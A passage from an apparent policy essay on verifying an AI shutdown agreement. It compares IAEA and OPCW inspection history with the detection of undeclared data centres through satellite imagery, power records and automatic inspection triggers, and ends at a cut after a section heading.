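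Iraq also tested how well remote tools work without inspectors on the ground. Inspections stopped in December 1998 and did not resume until November 2002. In between, the IAEA had satellite images and defectors' stories, and from May 2002 it reviewed every contract to export goods to Iraq. Baute writes that this was far from enough to establish what was happening there, and that outsiders accepted the most pessimistic interpretations uncritically. After returning, inspectors carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. An American-led search after the invasion found nothing to contradict him. Remote tools had been too weak to expose Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, and they were also too weak to dispel the later suspicion that Iraq had revived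 it.

### Natanz and the Kalaye Electric workshop

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, held a press conference about nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak that Iran had not declared to the IAEA. The Congressional Research Service describes the exiles' record as mixed, but notes that their claims gave the agency leverage to investigate. In September ElBaradei asked an Iranian vice-president whether Iran was building a large underground facility at Natanz. Iran agreed to a visit, which took place in February 2003. According to a summary of the agency's findings in Daily Alert, ElBaradei learned there that a pilot enrichment plant was nearly complete and that a much larger one was under construction. The first public lead on Natanz was therefore a tip, which a visit confirmed six months later.

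The Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran was a harder case, because a visitor could not tell from the building what had happened inside. Published allegations had drawn the agency's attention to it. The IAEA (2003) reported in June that Iran admitted the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but said that nobody had used nuclear material there and that all testing had been by simulation. If this was true, Iran had not needed to declare the workshop under its safeguards agreement. The agency asked to take swipe samples, and Iran at first refused.

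Inspectors finally took the samples between 9 and 12 August 2003, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran had extensively altered the premises since their first visit in March. The cloths still picked up particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, according to a later IAEA report. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas. A tip had provided the lead here too, but particle analysis was needed to disprove Iran's account.

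The highly enriched particles were also easy to misread. RFE/RL (2003) reported in August that inspectors had found some at Natanz as well, and one possible explanation was that Iran had already made material close to bomb grade. PBS (2003) reported Iran's explanation that the particles had come in on contaminated equipment bought abroad. Two years later the IAEA compared them with samples from Pakistan, where the equipment came from, and found that on balance the results supported Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched uranium. A particle can prove that enriched uranium, or something that had touched it, was once in a room, but not who enriched it.

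Such traces last a long time. From 2019 the IAEA investigated four more undeclared places in Iran: Lavisan-Shian, Marivan, Varamin and Turquz-Abad (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025). Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at every site except Lavisan-Shian, and Iran never gave a technically credible explanation for them, UN News (2025) reported. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* reports that in May 2025 the agency concluded that every site except Turquz-Abad had belonged to a secret programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The particles at Marivan and Varamin had therefore lasted more than 15 years after the work ended.

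### The reactor at Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israel bombed a large building at Dair Alzour, in the desert of eastern Syria. By the end of October Syria had removed much of the equipment, demolished what was left and levelled the ground. Nobody told the IAEA until April 2008 that the building might have been a nuclear reactor. Syria told the agency that it had been a missile-related military site.

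The first lead had come from states' own intelligence. To test it, the agency had to combine several kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive alone, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) sets out:

- In satellite images taken before the bombing, the building had about the same dimensions as the small reactor at Yongbyon. In images taken shortly afterwards, analysts could make out shielding and a pond for spent fuel among the ruins.
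- Pipes had brought river water to the building and carried it back to the river downstream, as a reactor's cooling would require. Syria said that the pumps served a water treatment works 5 km away, but the works had no connection to them until after the bombing.
- Swipe samples from June 2008 contained man-made particles of natural uranium, as well as graphite and stainless steel. Syria said that the uranium came from Israel's missiles. The agency thought this unlikely, given the particles' shape and distribution.
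- Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. It said that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, while the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. It stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It added that absolute proof of compliance or noncompliance was impossible, so it had to draw reasonable inferences from everything it knew. It could reach no conclusion about three other places that might have been connected with the reactor. The agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations that year and reported it to the Security Council, but Syria still did not cooperate.

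In 2024, 17 years after the bombing, inspectors took samples at those three places. One of them yielded many man-made particles of natural uranium, some of which were consistent with a step in processing uranium ore (Arms Control Association, 2025). The Syrian government then fell, and on 17 July 2026 its successor wrote to the agency about a site that inspectors had never heard of. In August inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach the uranium behind them (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). That is more than seven times the IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium, which is 10 tonnes.

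At Dair Alzour, the Syrians uncovered cooling equipment that matched a reactor's. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, said the reactor had been almost complete and that Syria had very possibly set off explosions of its own to hinder an investigation. On 9 September, the agency's board declared that Syria was no longer in breach. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) noted that the agency's report still called the building "very likely" a reactor.

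The IAEA was therefore right about the reactor in 2011, despite the demolition, but in 18 years of investigation it did not find the fuel. Satellite images could not show uranium behind a wall, and swipe samples were no use until inspectors knew where to take them. The IAEA learned of the site only because the new government reported it.

### Recognising a data centre from the air

Inspectors can't detect a language model with swipe samples, as they can nuclear material, so a search for undeclared AI sites has to rely on other signs. The best sign of a large site is cooling equipment, because a data centre above a certain size needs outdoor machinery to get rid of its heat.

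Koopmanschap and Barten report results from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it detected every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, since a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

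False alarms matter as much as misses in a search. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000 would produce 5,000 false leads in a country with 5 million commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so most of the flagged buildings would not be data centres that large.

There is a physical reason to expect detection to fail somewhere around 10 MW. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and in the United States they stand mostly on very large buildings. About 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre of 10 MW can fit into 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers next to it looks out of place. Smaller data centres use the same equipment as their neighbours:

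| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | Ordinary buildings with similar cooling | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few of this size | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
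| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is less optimistic even about large sites. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, followed the construction of a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The company announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. The steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August. Pictures from May 2024 already showed fenced construction yards, five months before the company announced the project. Satellites are good at tracking construction because it changes a wide area over many months.

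But the analyst knew where to look. The study concludes that ordinary satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, since even a very large one may look like any other big industrial building. They are also poor at showing whether a finished site is running, since cars in the car park mean only that staff are probably there. Counting visible equipment can help. At the study's other site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. Estimates based on the site's cooling equipment put its power use between 200 and 500 MW, a very wide range that includes the published capacity of 300 MW.

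Epoch AI, whose data the study draws on, starts its search with news reports, rumours and existing databases, then checks building permits and pictures. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any of these sources, and that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Even when Epoch AI has mapped a site perfectly, its users may be unknown because AI companies keep some of their rental agreements secret, so a verifier who finds a building may not know whether a company that has declared a shutdown is using it.

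### Heat and electricity

Thermal satellites could help show whether a site is running. They measure infrared radiation, so a warm roof or a working chiller stands out. The Federation of American Scientists recommends research on HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, whose pictures have a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a building of 2,000 square metres fills about 160 pixels, while a 12-metre container that holds 100 chips fills two or three. The container would be hard to tell from a bakery or a cold store. Thermal pictures seem better suited to checking a site that its owner has declared closed, as a supplement to the meters inside. Each picture also shows only the moment the satellite passed overhead.

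Electricity records cover every hour of the year, so they can show the large, steady load that a data centre draws day and night. Most offices and shops use much less at night. The power company's data on all its customers would be more useful for a search than the single bills that help to check a declared site. But other businesses also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The power company can therefore see a 10 MW load but can't tell from its size alone that it belongs to an AI site, and a 0.1 MW load is hard to pick out among millions of others.

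Satellite images and power records work better together because they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellite images leave 5,000 candidate buildings in a country, and power records show a steady load of several megawatts at 300 of them. If 200 of those are known factories or hospitals, inspectors have a manageable 100 left to ask about. Inspectors can get satellite images without anyone's permission, but they need a power company to hand over its records. A government hiding a site could tell the company to refuse, or could alter the data first. A site with its own generators would not appear in the records.

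Two other methods are less useful. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because most of the data in AI training moves between chips inside the building. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration and noise of cooling machinery, even from an underground hall, but only at close range. They could therefore help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but could not be used to search a whole country.

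### What is left after the chips stop

Inspectors reached Dair Alzour nine months after the bombing and found uranium in the levelled ground. If they reached a secret data centre nine months after its owner cleared it out, they might find an empty hall with a large power connection. Unlike enrichment, which leaves particles that can last for years, inference leaves no lasting physical trace outside the building. The warm air disperses, the current stops, and a lorry can take the chips to another site. Archived satellite pictures and old invoices could still show that someone had a data centre there, but probably not what it was used for.

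Uranium particles can also be linked to a specific activity more easily than heat or electricity use can. Uranium enriched to 60% can only have come from an enrichment plant, whether in Iran or in Pakistan, but ten megawatts of heat could come from a language model, a weather forecast or a cryptocurrency mine. The signs of an AI site are therefore short-lived and ambiguous, unlike those that exposed the work at Kalaye.

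The IAEA could arrive late at Kalaye because traces of uranium were still there. An AI verifier would have to find a site while it was running, or at least collect pictures and power data continuously from the first day of the shutdown, so that it could check them when a tip arrived later. Tips would matter even more than they did for Natanz, but there would be less to check them against. Inspectors could use a cotton cloth to test a tip that a workshop had handled uranium, but a tip that a data centre had run a forbidden model last winter could come down to one person's word against another's.

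The IAEA's route analysis is also less useful for verifying an AI shutdown. A hidden enrichment programme has to obtain uranium, convert it, build centrifuges and run them for months, and a verifier could notice any of these steps. A company that already has a trained model needs only a copy of the weights, some chips and a power supply. The copy leaves no outward sign, so the verifier has to look for the chips and the electricity. Obtaining chips is the easiest step to trace, but an owner may have set some aside before the shutdown. Tracking chips from the factory onwards is therefore probably more useful than any improvement in satellites, provided it starts early enough.

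### What fits below 10 megawatts

A site just below the 10 MW limit could hold almost 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly a hundred times the significant quantity proposed earlier and, on the cautious figures used there, enough to do the work of about 86,000 people. Satellites can therefore reliably find only sites that are far larger than the smallest sites that matter. It is as if nuclear inspectors could detect a hidden store of plutonium only once it held enough for a hundred bombs.

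The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that with active concealment, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. An owner can stay small, make a site resemble something ordinary, or avoid depending on outside suppliers who keep records. Each has a drawback. Disguising a building, for example, requires builders who know what it is for. Syria added walls and a roof to disguise its reactor, and analysts later recognised the alterations in a photograph. So concealment can remove one sign and create another, but the verifier has to look for the new one.

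Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10 MW figure only on Clymer's analysis, and note that intelligence agencies may do better than published research. Agencies can combine images with intercepted messages and informants, and concentrate on a few suspect organisations instead of a whole country. Outsiders cannot tell how much this lowers the detection limit. A verifier relying on public methods should not claim to have ruled out sites smaller than 10 MW.

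A search can still be useful within that limit. Colossus has a published capacity of 300 MW, so a hidden 10 MW site would have about 3% of its power. If no large undeclared site exists, a company that has closed its declared ones probably cannot secretly train a new model of the largest kind or serve millions of users. It could still keep running an existing model for its own researchers or for a ministry, which a declared shutdown of internal use is meant to prevent.

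## Getting inspectors into a suspected site in time

Once a tip, a satellite picture or a power record points to a particular building, inspectors have to get inside before the owner can clear it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for these "challenge inspections", but no member appears to have used them in 29 years.

### The challenge inspection, hour by hour

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes online, sets out the procedure. A state that wants an inspection must identify the country to be inspected, the team's point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer it will send. It must also say which rules it thinks the country has broken and give the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location at first, as long as the OPCW's Director-General can pass it to the inspected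 state at least 12 hours before the team arrives.

The Executive Council can block an inspection only within 12 hours of the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against the block. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, concludes in a chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006) that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

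The deadlines below apply to sites the inspected state has not declared and run from the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after arrival | The inspected state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours | If the state rejects the boundary that the requesting state drew around the site, it proposes a wider one |
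| 36 hours | The state brings the team to the boundary, where inspectors begin watching the exits themselves |
| 108 hours | The state lets the team inside |
| Up to 84 hours on site | The team inspects, unless the state agrees to a longer stay |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report |

The 108 hours allow 36 hours for inspectors to reach the boundary and 72 hours to argue about where it should run. With the 12 hours' notice, the inspected state has about five days to prepare. It has much less time at a chemical plant it has already declared, where it must bring the team to the boundary within 24 hours and let it in after a briefing of at most three hours. So entry is slowest at undeclared sites, which are the main reason for challenge inspections.

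For the first 24 hours after the notice, nobody has to record what leaves the site. The inspected state then monitors its own gates until the inspectors arrive. The OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of a 28-expert workshop. Even after inspectors take over, they may search departing lorries but not people or private cars. In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change. The inspectors could not search them all, so they concentrated on tankers and lorries carrying drums.

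Asada cites experts who thought the five days acceptable for chemical weapons, because modern equipment can detect traces in a reaction vessel even after thorough cleaning. Inspectors waiting outside can also sample air, soil and waste water within 50 metres of the boundary.

Inspectors might not even arrive on schedule. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named a point of entry, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Another 29 gave inspectors visas valid for a year or less, although the convention requires at least two years. The OPCW also has no aircraft of its own. In the workshop's fictional case, a team of 30 had to rely on two flights a day, each with ten free seats, so it would have needed two days just to leave Amsterdam.

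### Nuclear inspections

IAEA inspectors can move faster if a state has an Additional Protocol, which allows visits at 24 or two hours' notice. These visits are called complementary access. The agency itself decides whether to make one, so no government has to accuse another. Asada thinks states expected complementary access to fill the gap between routine inspections, which don't always work, and special inspections, which are politically sensitive.

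But a state can break the notice rules by refusing to let inspectors in on time. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared places in Iran. Iran, which was then applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, refused for seven months, until late August. The IAEA still found uranium particles at both places.

The IAEA can request a special inspection in any state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, even one without an Additional Protocol, if the state's information is not enough for the agency to do its job. There is no fixed deadline, and the agency must agree on access with the state. If the state refuses, the agency's board can call on it to act without delay.

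The board did this with North Korea. In February 1993 the IAEA, which had a clear legal right to inspect, requested access to the two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. North Korea refused, and the board gave it a month to reconsider. The demand set off a crisis. On 12 March, before the deadline, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the board reported North Korea to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but it still did not let inspectors into the two sites to take samples.

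The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to prevent this kind of open-ended dispute. If the IAEA suspected undeclared work somewhere, it first asked Iran for an explanation and could then request access. The two sides had 14 days to agree. If they failed, a commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The commission had eight members: Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

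Supporters of the deal argued that 24 days was too short to remove traces of uranium, and evidence from the Kalaye workshop supports this. Critics replied that Iran could hide other work in that time, such as making centrifuge parts or testing explosives without nuclear material. In this respect, running an AI model is much more like the critics' examples than like work with uranium.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Time from notice to entry | What can stop it |
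|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Any member state | About 5 days at most | 31 of 41 Council votes, or the host's refusal |
| Complementary access | IAEA | 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit to the same site | The host's refusal |
| Special inspection | IAEA | No fixed limit | The host's refusal |
| Iran deal | IAEA | 24 days from the request for access | Too few votes in the commission, or Iran's refusal |

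### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The OPCW confirmed in its July 2025 update that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, and none seems to have done so by early December 2026. There have been many accusations, including some by the United States against Iran, but the United States never asked for an inspection. In 2000 it alleged that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical agents. In 2003 it told a conference of the convention's members that it believed Iran had stocks of several types of agent and had made some nerve agents. Iran denied this and accused the United States of violations of its own.

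One reason, according to Asada, is the fear that inspectors might miss a well-hidden programme and that the public would probably take their report as proof of innocence. The United States would then have found it harder to justify acting against Iran on its own. During the negotiations, it had also opposed letting OPCW members rule, after an inspection, on whether a state had broken the convention. The final text requires the Council only to "address" any concerns.

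Iran could also have retaliated by requesting an inspection of an American site. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, but the convention gives no member a right to refuse. The United States might therefore have had to choose between opening a sensitive site and violating the convention.

A request can also expose a state's intelligence, because it must include the information behind the suspicion. The experts in Tucker's workshop expected anything a state told the Council to leak. A state could rely on press reports instead, since the convention sets no standard of evidence, but the inspectors would need more precise information to know where to look.

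Other states have preferred to act outside the procedure. A week after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, including the Barzah research centre near Damascus. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, since they could have given inspectors the locations they targeted. Greengarden counts 12 Council members likely to support a request, one more than needed to stop the Council from blocking it, and suggests a joint request to make retaliation harder.

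The record at Barzah weakens this argument. OPCW inspectors were already visiting the centre under a separate Council decision. On 19 January 2017 they notified Syria that they would come on 29 January. Syria postponed the visit on security grounds. The inspectors arrived on 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice, and did not see every area. A second visit in November found no sign of a violation. A challenge inspection in 2018 could easily have found none either.

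Governments continue to prefer less confrontational methods. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked Russia for a formal clarification under the convention, and Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Britain used its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* to urge Sudan to publish the results of its own investigation into reported chemical attacks. Russia, which accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to Fenin's *Следствие везли* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The visit will not be a surprise, since the newspaper could announce it weeks ahead.

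The OPCW's staff cannot make up for the states' reluctance, because they may not start an investigation themselves (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). They have carried out special missions in several countries by other routes, but even a cooperative host cannot always receive them quickly. In 2025 Syria's new government and the OPCW postponed a visit to a military base for safety reasons. On 4 January 2026 Syria sent the information needed for a safe visit, and the inspectors arrived 23 days later (OPCW, 2026).

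### Can an unused right still deter?

A government planning a secret weapons plant has to consider that any other treaty member could send inspectors there within days. It may decide not to build the plant or have to spend more on hiding it. Either way, the right to an inspection has had an effect without anyone using it. Nobody can count these successes because they leave no public record.

Syria's undeclared munitions and the 2017 sarin attack, which OPCW investigators attributed to its air force, are evidence that the deterrent is weak. By 2017 nobody had requested a challenge inspection in 20 years, and Syria's leaders had good reason to expect that nobody would. Britain has argued that challenge inspections would deter more if states used them regularly, and participants in Tucker's workshop thought one or two a year would be desirable. India objected that entering another country's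 house should not become routine.

In Europe, regular use made inspections less hostile. Under a 1986 agreement on military activities, a state could request an inspection only if it doubted another state's compliance and gave its reasons. Requests became routine, and in 1994 the participating states dropped both conditions. Asada suggests that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could start similarly by requesting inspections of friendly states over small technical questions. That would be easier than amending the treaty, but no friendly states have tried it.

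A right to inspect suspected sites is probably better than none even if nobody uses it, because a violator cannot be sure that it will stay unused. But it deters violations only if inspectors would be likely to find something when they arrived.

### What an AI company can remove before inspectors arrive

Even two hours' notice would be far too long to catch a model running, because a company can stop one in seconds. If the company has encrypted the stored weights, it can make them unreadable almost as quickly by destroying the key. If it wants to save a copy first, a fast drive can copy a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, roughly 700 gigabytes, in about 12 minutes. An employee could then carry the drive out in a coat pocket, and under chemical weapons inspection rules, inspectors could not search the employee.

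Moving the chips takes longer. They usually sit in servers of eight, and each server weighs more than 100 kg. The table is based on the assumption that one crew can disconnect a server and load it onto a lorry in 15 minutes.

| Site | Servers | Time for one crew | Time for ten crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | 13 | About 3 hours | Half an hour |
| 1,000 chips | 125 | 31 hours | About 3 hours |
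| 10,000 chips | 1,250 | 13 days | 31 hours |

On these assumptions, if the owner got two hours' notice, inspectors would usually still find some chips even at a small site, unless the owner had several crews ready. After 24 hours' notice, inspectors would still find some of the chips at a large site but probably none at a small one. The chemical weapons timetable would be far too slow, because ten crews could remove almost 7,700 chips in the 24 hours before anyone has to watch the gates.

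Finding chips would matter most at an undeclared site. Under the 100-chip threshold proposed earlier, a room with 1,000 undeclared chips would be a violation even with the power off. Inspectors could prove the violation by counting the chips, even if they could not prove that the chips had been running a model the day before. At a declared site the chips are supposed to be there, so arriving late and finding them idle would prove almost nothing about whether they had been running earlier.

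To show what happened before the visit, inspectors need records that the operator could not change. Suppose a power company's readings show that a building drew a steady 1 megawatt for three months, then its power use dropped to 0.1 megawatts 20 minutes after the owner received notice. That is suspicious, but the building could have been a cryptocurrency mine. If inspectors then find 1,000 AI chips inside, the readings and the chips together make a strong case. An internet provider's records could also show when data left the building and how much. Logs showing which model ran would be better still, but only if an outside party had been receiving copies all along.

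The verifier should therefore secure these records before it notifies the owner. This would work against a company hiding a site from its government, but much less well against a government that controlled the power company. In that case, the verifier would have to rely on satellite pictures and whatever foreign suppliers could provide.

Inspectors would also need skills that earlier inspectorates lacked. Tucker reported in 2002 that the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so its teams could examine a hard disk only as far as their other training allowed. The convention also lets the host log off its computers to protect secrets. At a data centre, this could hide nearly everything inspectors need to see.

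A verifier can avoid having to give notice at declared sites by stationing inspectors there permanently, but this doesn't help with sites it doesn't know about. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari cite this example in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal that Uppsala University published in June 2026. Inspectors living next to a large data centre could reach the chip halls in minutes.

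### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate for a future AI treaty. Its main tool would be a network that continuously collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with voluntary readings from companies. An anomaly in the computing data could start an on-site inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. States could still request inspections, and the largest sites would also receive routine visits.

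In 1989, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, Britain proposed "ad hoc" inspections that any state could request without alleging a breach. Developing countries rejected them because they thought them too similar to challenge inspections and did not want more inspectors in their factories. The Uppsala proposal goes further because no state has to request the inspection.

This would remove several of the reasons states have for not requesting an inspection. With no accuser, there is nobody to retaliate against and no secret source to expose. An inspection that found nothing would be less embarrassing, because inspectors could blame the data instead of a government. The researchers also argue that states do not use challenge inspections when a violator has a powerful patron. Syria, which had Russia's support, fits this argument, but the chemical record cannot establish it, because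 states have not requested inspections of countries without patrons either.

An automatic trigger also depends on the data it receives, so a hidden site with its own generators could escape it. If the threshold became public, owners could stay just below it. Governments would argue about where to set the threshold, so some of the political dispute would move from individual inspection requests to the design of the system. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that design for later work and do not discuss the consequences of false alarms, which could determine whether the system is usable.

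To see how large that burden could be, suppose there are 20,000 data centres, the middle of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for sites above 0.1 megawatts. Five of them are breaking the rules, and the network detects four of those in a year. Each alarm leads to a visit by ten inspectors, about the size of the teams in trial challenge inspections. A visit takes each inspector a week, including travel and the report, and an inspector works 45 weeks a year.

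| False alarms at each site | Visits a year | Inspectors needed | Visits that find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 20,000 | 4,400 | 1 in 5,000 |
| One every 10 years | 2,000 | 440 | 1 in 500 |
| One every 100 years | 200 | 45 | 1 in 50 |

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to the Uppsala researchers, and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. An AI inspectorate of similar size could therefore handle only a very low rate of false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip, and at that rate it would raise about 1,000 a year. Grid data would produce false alarms at a different rate, but nobody has shown that it can reveal a hidden group of 100 chips with fewer than one false alarm per site in ten years.

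Besides costing money, every visit interrupts an innocent company's work and risks exposing its secrets. Companies would therefore press for a higher threshold for inspections, which would let more violations through. Inspectors who had made hundreds of pointless visits might also search the next building less carefully.

The network could instead wait for two different signals. If each site had one false power alarm and one false network alarm a year, each lasting a day, they would coincide at only about 55 of the 20,000 sites. That assumes the two kinds of alarm are independent, but they often would not be, because a new customer can increase both power use and network traffic. Requiring both signals would also miss a site that produced only one.

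Inspectors could also make fewer visits by asking questions first. After an alarm, the owner could automatically be required to explain it within a few hours, and inspectors would go only if the explanation did not match the outside records. Similarly, under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally gives a state the chance to clear up an inconsistency before requesting access. At a chemical plant, this warning gives the owner time to clean up. At an AI site, the extra delay matters less, because the owner can stop the model in seconds anyway and someone else already holds the useful evidence. The delay matters more at a small undeclared site, where the owner could remove the chips before answering.

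Automatic inspection triggers are most promising for large declared sites, where the verifier can install its own meters and learn what normal work looks like. For undeclared sites, they would probably work better for choosing which buildings to investigate than for sending a team automatically. States might accept automatic triggers more readily if a council could cancel an inspection by a three-quarters vote, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That would stop absurd inspections without letting one government block an inspection to protect an ally. The host could still refuse entry, and the verifier would then have to judge the case on the outside records and the refusal itself.

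## Letting inspectors check without exposing secrets

A host that refuses inspectors may have nothing illegal to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because of the obstruction, the inspections never reassured other governments, and this contributed to the war of 2003.

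Access that proves compliance can also show a rival where to attack, what a factory can produce or how weak an army is. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control in general.

### The least access that works and the most a host can accept

Their mathematical model has two states. One could arm in secret, while the other monitors it and can respond by arming or attacking. The monitored state will keep an agreement only if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could expect to gain. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the condition is:

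[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the cheater loses if the agreement collapses, G is what it gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of success, monitoring must have at least a 63% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 25%, the required chance of detection rises to 87%. The faster someone can cheat, the closer the monitoring has to be, which is a problem for a technology that its owner can restart within hours.

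The condition sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, because the monitoring state may learn so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. If monitoring exposed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible in the model, since the monitored state could safely give inspectors full access.

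Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, governments agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the trade-off important, but it does not rule out other reasons for failure.

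Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, mentions several kinds of secrets in a data centre: how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a company organises its training. The model weights are a bigger risk because, unlike a nuclear reactor, an inspector could copy them and leave with the technology itself.

### Where AI falls among the other technologies

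Daley draws on two variables proposed by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

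| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Effect on inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hard | Low: mainly power stations and bombs | Close access needed, but it reveals little about other forces |
| Chemical | Hard | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Close access needed, and companies fear for trade secrets |
| Biological | Hard | High, especially in medicine and industry | Close access needed, and it could expose many unrelated secrets |
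| AI | Hard | Growing in both armed forces and industry | As for biology |

Biology is the discouraging comparison for AI. The biological convention has no inspectorate, and industry's worries about confidentiality were one of the reasons.

But the variables concern military and civilian use, and a total shutdown bans both. Inspectors at a closed site only have to check whether the chips are running, which they can do from outside the chips. A total shutdown is therefore more like the limits on warships than like a ban on biological weapons. If some uses are exempted, inspectors again have the harder task of working out what a running chip is doing. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also find that states at war have generally respected complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

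### What a chemical plant may hide

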